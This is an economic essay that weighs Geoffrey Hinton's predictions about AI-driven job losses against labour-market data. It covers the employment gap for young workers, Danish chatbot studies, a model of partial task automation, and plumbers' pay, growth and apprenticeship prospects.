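Over-hiring after the pandemic, particularly in technology, is another possible explanation, but the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. A general hiring slump is harder to dismiss. It hurts young people most, because they need to be hired while older workers only need to keep their jobs. It could also hit exposed occupations hardest, because more of their staff start work after university. But the researchers found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which the university explanation does not predict.

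Adjusting for education weakens the result most. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference between the most and least exposed groups falls from 17.9 points to 9.1. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8.0 points, with a margin of error running from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 3. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates in these years. But if AI mainly replaces work that people learn to do at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. These data cannot separate the two explanations.

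Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that they cannot yet settle the cause, and that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. AI probably explains some of the gap, since no rival explanation accounts for both the age pattern and the link with handing tasks over to AI, but that part could be much less than 19 per cent. Hinton was right that young people were finding it harder to get work in these occupations, and the evidence for his explanation is stronger now than when he gave it.

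### Denmark

Danish data allow a more direct test because they show which workers and workplaces adopted chatbots. The first version of Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* used surveys from late 2023 and 2024, covering 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. It compared how pay and hours changed for those who had adopted chatbots and those who had not.

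The latest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), still finds no effect on earnings or hours, although most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots and workers said they were more productive. According to an abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the researchers could rule out effects larger than 2 per cent two years on, including in early-career jobs. The work itself had changed, with employers giving people new tasks such as checking AI output and connecting AI to other systems, according to the University of Chicago's summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*.

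Interest rates cannot easily distort this comparison, because they affect firms with and without chatbots. But the method misses any effect of AI that reaches both groups. A firm without chatbots might stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them soon, and its hiring would then look no different from that of a firm that had adopted chatbots. The surveys are also from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions and could not yet complete long tasks.

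### Why faster tasks do not remove whole jobs

In their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, quoted in Chicago Booth Review, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu write that "AI can automate a task inside a job without automating the entire job." They describe most jobs as bundles of tasks that have to be done together. Hinton overlooked this in his prediction about radiologists, and he overlooks it again in his example of his niece, where he treats answering letters as her whole job.

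Suppose AI speeds up a share s of the hours in a job by a factor of k, and the amount of work stays the same. The hours left are

1 − s + s/k.

If AI speeds up the tasks that fill half of a job's hours by a factor of five, the job still takes 60 per cent of the original time, with 50 per cent for the unchanged tasks and 10 per cent for the faster ones. Hours fall by 40 per cent, not the 80 per cent that Hinton's example implies.

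| Share of hours AI can help with | Hours left out of 100 if AI makes them five times faster | Hours left out of 100 if AI does them entirely |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80 | 75 |
| 50% | 60 | 50 |
| 75% | 40 | 25 |
| 90% | 28 | 10 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 |

Once AI does some of a job's tasks quickly, the time it can still save depends more on which tasks it cannot do than on how much faster it gets. If AI cannot do the tasks that take up half of a worker's hours, making it faster cannot remove more than half of those hours. New tasks can also fill some of the time saved, as in Denmark. Broady and colleagues mention that most developers at the music service Spotify no longer need to write code and only review what AI writes. Writing code looked like the core of their job, but the company still employs them.

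Hinton could accept all of this and still expect heavy job losses. If the hours needed fell by 40 per cent, an office of ten would lose four jobs unless lower prices brought in more work. The share of hours AI can help with also grows as AI improves. If that share rose from 50 to 90 per cent, with the same saving on each of those hours, the hours still needed would fall from 60 to 28 out of every original 100.

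Slow adoption is a second reason why unemployment has not risen as AI has become more capable. Only 25 per cent of American workplaces use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg cites, and many of those may use it for very little. But adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. Slow adoption gives people time to change occupation, but the losses could still come later, so a calm job market in 2026 is weak evidence about the job market in 2032.

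Goldman expects much larger losses than it has counted so far. In June 2026 it raised its estimate of the American jobs that generative AI could displace to over 9 per cent, or about 15 million, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). Over ten years, that would be 125,000 jobs a month. Employers hire more than 5 million people a month, so most of those displaced could probably find other work. Over two years, it would be 625,000 jobs a month, and unemployment would reach about 13 per cent if none of those displaced found another job. Hinton's forecast of mass unemployment therefore depends on how fast employers cut jobs, and he has never given a date for that.

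### The capability claim for 2026

On CNN in December 2025, Hinton said AI was "already able to replace jobs in call centers" and predicted that in 2026 it would be able to replace many other jobs, as Ma reported. Less than four weeks of 2026 remain.

AI did improve. Hinton said then that it could handle coding projects of about an hour, and that this length was doubling every seven months. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. At his rate, going from one hour to an eight-hour day would take three doublings, or 21 months. It took less than a year, although the best models could already handle projects longer than an hour when he spoke.

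Whether AI can replace whole jobs is much less clear. Broady and colleagues cite an estimate by Massenkoff and McCrory, based on Anthropic's usage data, that AI could automate nearly 75 per cent of the tasks in computer programming. Programming suits AI unusually well, yet people would still have to do more than a quarter of the tasks. The estimate dates from the first half of 2026, so the share that AI could automate may have grown since.

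Hinton's claim was about half right. He was right that AI would get much better in 2026 and could take over many more tasks, but there is still no evidence that it can do many whole jobs to an employer's standard.

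## The advice to train as a plumber

Hinton recommended plumbing three times in his June 2025 interview with Bartlett, two years after suggesting it at the Collision conference. He said it would be "a long time" before AI was as good as people at physical manipulation, so "a good bet would be to be a plumber". He later called plumbers "less at risk". When Bartlett asked what he would tell his own children, Hinton replied that they had enough money because he had worked at Google, but that he would otherwise tell them to train as plumbers.

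The advice is a claim about relative risk, and it has a time limit. In The Singju Post's transcript, Bartlett immediately adds "until the humanoid robots show up". *The Last Safe Jobs in a World of AI Dominance*, a write-up of another interview with Hinton, suggests that such trades could be among the few careers "left untouched by automation", which implies more lasting safety than Hinton promised Bartlett.

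### Plumbers' jobs and pay

In its Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), the Bureau of Labor Statistics groups plumbers with pipefitters and steamfitters, who mostly install pipes in factories, power plants and large buildings. It counted 465,840 workers in this group in May 2025. Half earned more than $30.67 an hour, 25 per cent above the median for all workers.

| Occupation | Jobs, May 2025 | Median hourly pay | Median pay for a full-time year |
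|---|---|---|---|
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 465,840 | $30.67 | $63,800 |
| Electricians | 757,220 | $30.38 | $63,190 |
| Customer service representatives | 2,595,750 | $21.53 | $44,780 |
| Helpers of plumbers and other pipe workers | 44,330 | $20.36 | $42,350 |
| All workers | 155,495,730 | $24.51 | $50,980 |

Plumbers' pay advantage almost disappears when measured by the mean instead of the median. Plumbers average $72,170 a year, compared with $69,770 for all workers. High salaries for managers and professionals raise the overall average. Plumbing pays better than most jobs, but for someone choosing between an apprenticeship and a degree, the more relevant comparison is with graduates' pay.

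The number of plumbing jobs has grown by 6.8 per cent since May 2023, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 436,160. It had grown by less than 4 per cent in the previous 18 years, from the 420,770 reported in the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*. Changes in the Bureau's methods make the longer comparison rough.

Plumbers' median pay rose by only 1.3 per cent in the year to May 2025, while the median for all workers rose by 3 per cent. Wagedex's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters Salary*, which reworks the Bureau's data, gives a rise since 2019 of 15.7 per cent for plumbers and 24.5 per cent for the typical occupation. But wages in construction as a whole rose by 4.3 per cent over 2025, compared with 3.3 per cent across the private sector, according to the Associated General Contractors, a trade association.

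The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* projects that the trade will grow by about 4 per cent, from 504,500 jobs in 2024 to 527,200 in 2034. These totals are higher than the OEWS count because they include the self-employed. The Bureau expected 3 per cent growth for all occupations over the same decade. In its newer projections, for 2025 to 2035, it expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 4 per cent. These projections agree in direction with Hinton's view that plumbers are at less risk than office workers, although the Bureau assumes far slower technological change than he does.

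Other trades fit his reasoning at least as well. Construction Dive, a trade news site, cites the Bureau's projections of 9 per cent growth for electricians and 8 per cent for heating and cooling technicians. Electricians earn almost exactly what plumbers do.

### Building data centres

AI can do little of a plumber's work, and plumbers still have to fit pipes themselves. But a chatbot can help them prepare cost estimates, read blueprints, work out what materials a job needs and diagnose faults. If these tasks took a fifth of a plumber's hours and AI halved that time, the plumber would save a tenth of the working week.

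AI also creates work for plumbers, who install the pipes for data centres' cooling systems. Lichtenberg reports that economists at Goldman Sachs estimate construction jobs exposed to data centres have grown by 319,000 more since 2022 than if they had followed the broader construction trend. The estimate was 212,000 in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that data-centre construction was the main reason Goldman had cut its estimate of AI's net job losses from 16,000 a month to 11,000.

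The 319,000 is a gap between two growth rates, so it can widen when other construction slows. Contractor's *US Construction Sector Sees Steady Job Growth with 120,000 New Positions* (2026) reports that the whole industry added only 120,000 jobs in the year to August 2026. Still, the extra demand is real. In November, specialist contractors on non-residential buildings, including plumbing firms, added 8,800 jobs while American employers overall cut 6,000.

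The construction industry was also short of about 439,000 workers in November 2025, according to *Construction Industry Facing Worker Shortage Driven by Growth of Data Centers* (2026) by ITIF, an American technology think tank. The report says that data-centre work pays up to 30 per cent more than typical construction jobs.

### If the boom ends

If one in 20 of the 319,000 extra workers is a plumber or pipefitter, roughly the same share as in construction generally, data centres account for about 16,000 plumbing jobs, or 3 per cent of the trade. The true figure may well be higher because data centres need an unusual amount of pipework, but even three times as many jobs would be only about a tenth of the trade. Most other plumbers and pipefitters would still have work if the building work stopped, because existing homes and offices need repairs.

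Data-centre construction could stop fairly suddenly. A construction job lasts only until the building is finished, so the number of jobs depends on companies continually starting new projects. Voters are turning against these projects. In *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, Cameron (2026) cites a J.P. Morgan Asset Management count in which 40 of 41 local ballot measures in 2026 went against data-centre development. Companies also need to keep believing in the investment, which Lichtenberg puts at more than $1 trillion worldwide for 2026.

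In February 2005, during the American housing boom, Plumbing & Mechanical's *Plumbing Workforce To Grow 18 Percent* reported an official projection that the trade would grow from about 492,000 jobs in 2002 to 584,068 in 2012. The housing market then crashed, and in 2024 the trade had 504,500 jobs, about 80,000 fewer than projected for 2012. Someone who began an apprenticeship in 2005 because of that projection would have qualified in 2009 or 2010, during the slump.

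A collapse in AI spending would be the worst case for Hinton's advice. Plumbers would lose the extra work from data centres, and if companies stopped spending because AI had disappointed them, office workers would be less likely to lose their jobs to it.

### An apprentice who started in June 2025

It is too early to judge the advice by how the people who took it have fared. Most American plumbers learn the trade through a four- or five-year apprenticeship, with about 2,000 hours of paid on-the-job training each year and some classes. Someone who heard the Bartlett interview and started that month would qualify between mid-2029 and mid-2030. Someone who followed Hinton's advice at Collision in 2023 would normally qualify in mid-2027 at the earliest.

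The delay before qualifying may suit apprentices. Cameron reports that Goldman expects little change in the job market through 2027, with AI displacing more people after that. If Goldman is right, an apprentice who started in 2025 would qualify around the time office workers were losing jobs in larger numbers.

A call-centre worker who retrains as a plumber may not lose much in wages. The pay of plumbers' helpers is a rough guide to what an apprentice earns. A typical helper earns about $2,400 a year less than a typical customer service representative, so five years at that level would mean losing about $12,000. A typical plumber earns $19,000 a year more than the representative, and at that pay would make up the loss within a year. It would probably take somewhat longer in practice, because newly qualified plumbers earn less than the median. The larger obstacles are getting an apprenticeship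 and being fit enough for the job, which involves heavy lifting, cramped spaces and emergency calls at night.

### Room for displaced office workers

The United States has more than five customer service representatives for every plumber. If 5 per cent of those representatives retrained as plumbers, the plumbing trade would have to grow by 28 per cent to employ them.

The Bureau expects plumbing to add 22,700 jobs in ten years. Customer service lost almost six times as many in the year to May 2025, so a decade of growth in plumbing would offset about two months of those losses. Plumbing will have more vacancies than new jobs, about 44,000 a year, because plumbers retire or change jobs. But young people and others already entering the trade would fill most of them anyway.

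The skilled trades together could take many more people than plumbing alone. Electrical work should have about 81,000 openings a year, and heating and cooling about 40,100. Adding plumbing brings the total to roughly 165,000, which is still far too few to absorb the mass unemployment Hinton predicts. If AI displaced 15 million Americans, as Goldman estimates it could, there would be about 90 displaced workers for each of those yearly openings.

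Hinton was answering a question about what one person should do, for whom the size of the trade hardly matters. But a government could not use the same advice as a plan for everyone who loses an office job. Construction Dive reports that organisations are starting programmes to bring more people into skilled trades, but these reflect recruiters' hopes and are little evidence of how many people will finish the training.

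### What more plumbers would do to pay

If many people took Hinton's advice, plumbers' pay would fall. How far depends on the elasticity of demand for their time. Suppose that the price of an hour's plumbing moves in line with plumbers' pay, that the elasticity, e, is constant, and that pay adjusts until everyone has work. If the number of plumbers grows by a share s, pay is multiplied by

(1 + s)^(−1/e).

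| Elasticity of demand | Change in pay with 10% more plumbers | Change in pay with 25% more plumbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −17% | −36% |
| 1 | −9% | −20% |
| 2 | −5% | −11% |

Demand for repairs is probably inelastic, since people with a burst pipe will pay what they must and lower prices don't create more repairs. Demand for new bathrooms is more elastic. If the elasticity is 1 overall, 25 per cent more plumbers would push their median pay down to the present median for all workers. That increase is about 116,000 people, fewer than the number of customer service jobs that disappeared in the year to May 2025.

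Unions, trade associations and employers sponsor plumbing apprenticeships, and most states require a licence, so the number of plumbers cannot grow by a quarter in a year. These limits reduce competition for work, which protects the pay of people who do enter the trade.

Mass unemployment would also reduce demand for plumbers. Households that had lost their incomes might put off new bathrooms and do small repairs themselves, perhaps with a chatbot's instructions. If demand fell by 10 per cent at any given price, and the price elasticity of demand were 1, plumbers' pay would fall by 10 per cent even if nobody new joined the trade, and by 28 per cent if the number of plumbers also rose by a quarter. Plumbing's safety as a career therefore depends partly on Hinton being wrong about mass unemployment, or on governments replacing the lost incomes.

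### How long is "a long time"?

Hinton did not say how many years robots would need to match human hands, and the progress of chatbots is a poor guide to how long that might take. The doubling every seven months that he described to CNN concerns coding, which AI does entirely on a computer.

Official measures of exposure to AI do not show whether plumbing is a safe choice either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, sorts occupations from low to very high exposure by combining three measures of what AI could do in theory with two of what people use it for. The theoretical measures assume AI no more capable than that of mid-2023, and most of the five cover only language models, so a robot that could solder a pipe would hardly change a plumber's rating. The Bureau warns that low exposure does not mean an occupation "is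 safe from future technological change".

Robots have become better at perceiving and handling objects, but plumbing repairs are particularly hard for them. Every house is different, the pipes are often behind walls or under floors, and a mistake can flood the building. A robot would also have to move between sites, use many tools and cope with old fittings that do not match any plan. New buildings should be easier, because the pipes follow a design and builders can assemble sections in a factory. Robots may therefore take over some of the plumbing work on new data centres well before they can repair a leak in an old house.

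Capable robots would also spread more slowly than capable chatbots. A company can offer new software to millions of people at once, but replacing most American plumbers would mean building, selling and maintaining hundreds of thousands of machines, and each would have to cost less to run than employing a person at about $31 an hour.

Hinton's timetable still makes plumbing a doubtful choice for a whole career. He guesses that superintelligence, which would outdo plumbers too, will arrive between 2035 and 2045. By then, an apprentice who started on the day of the interview would have had 5 to 16 years as a qualified plumber. Building enough robots would add some years, but someone who started at 18 would be only 28 to 38 when superintelligence arrived, and might have to retrain.
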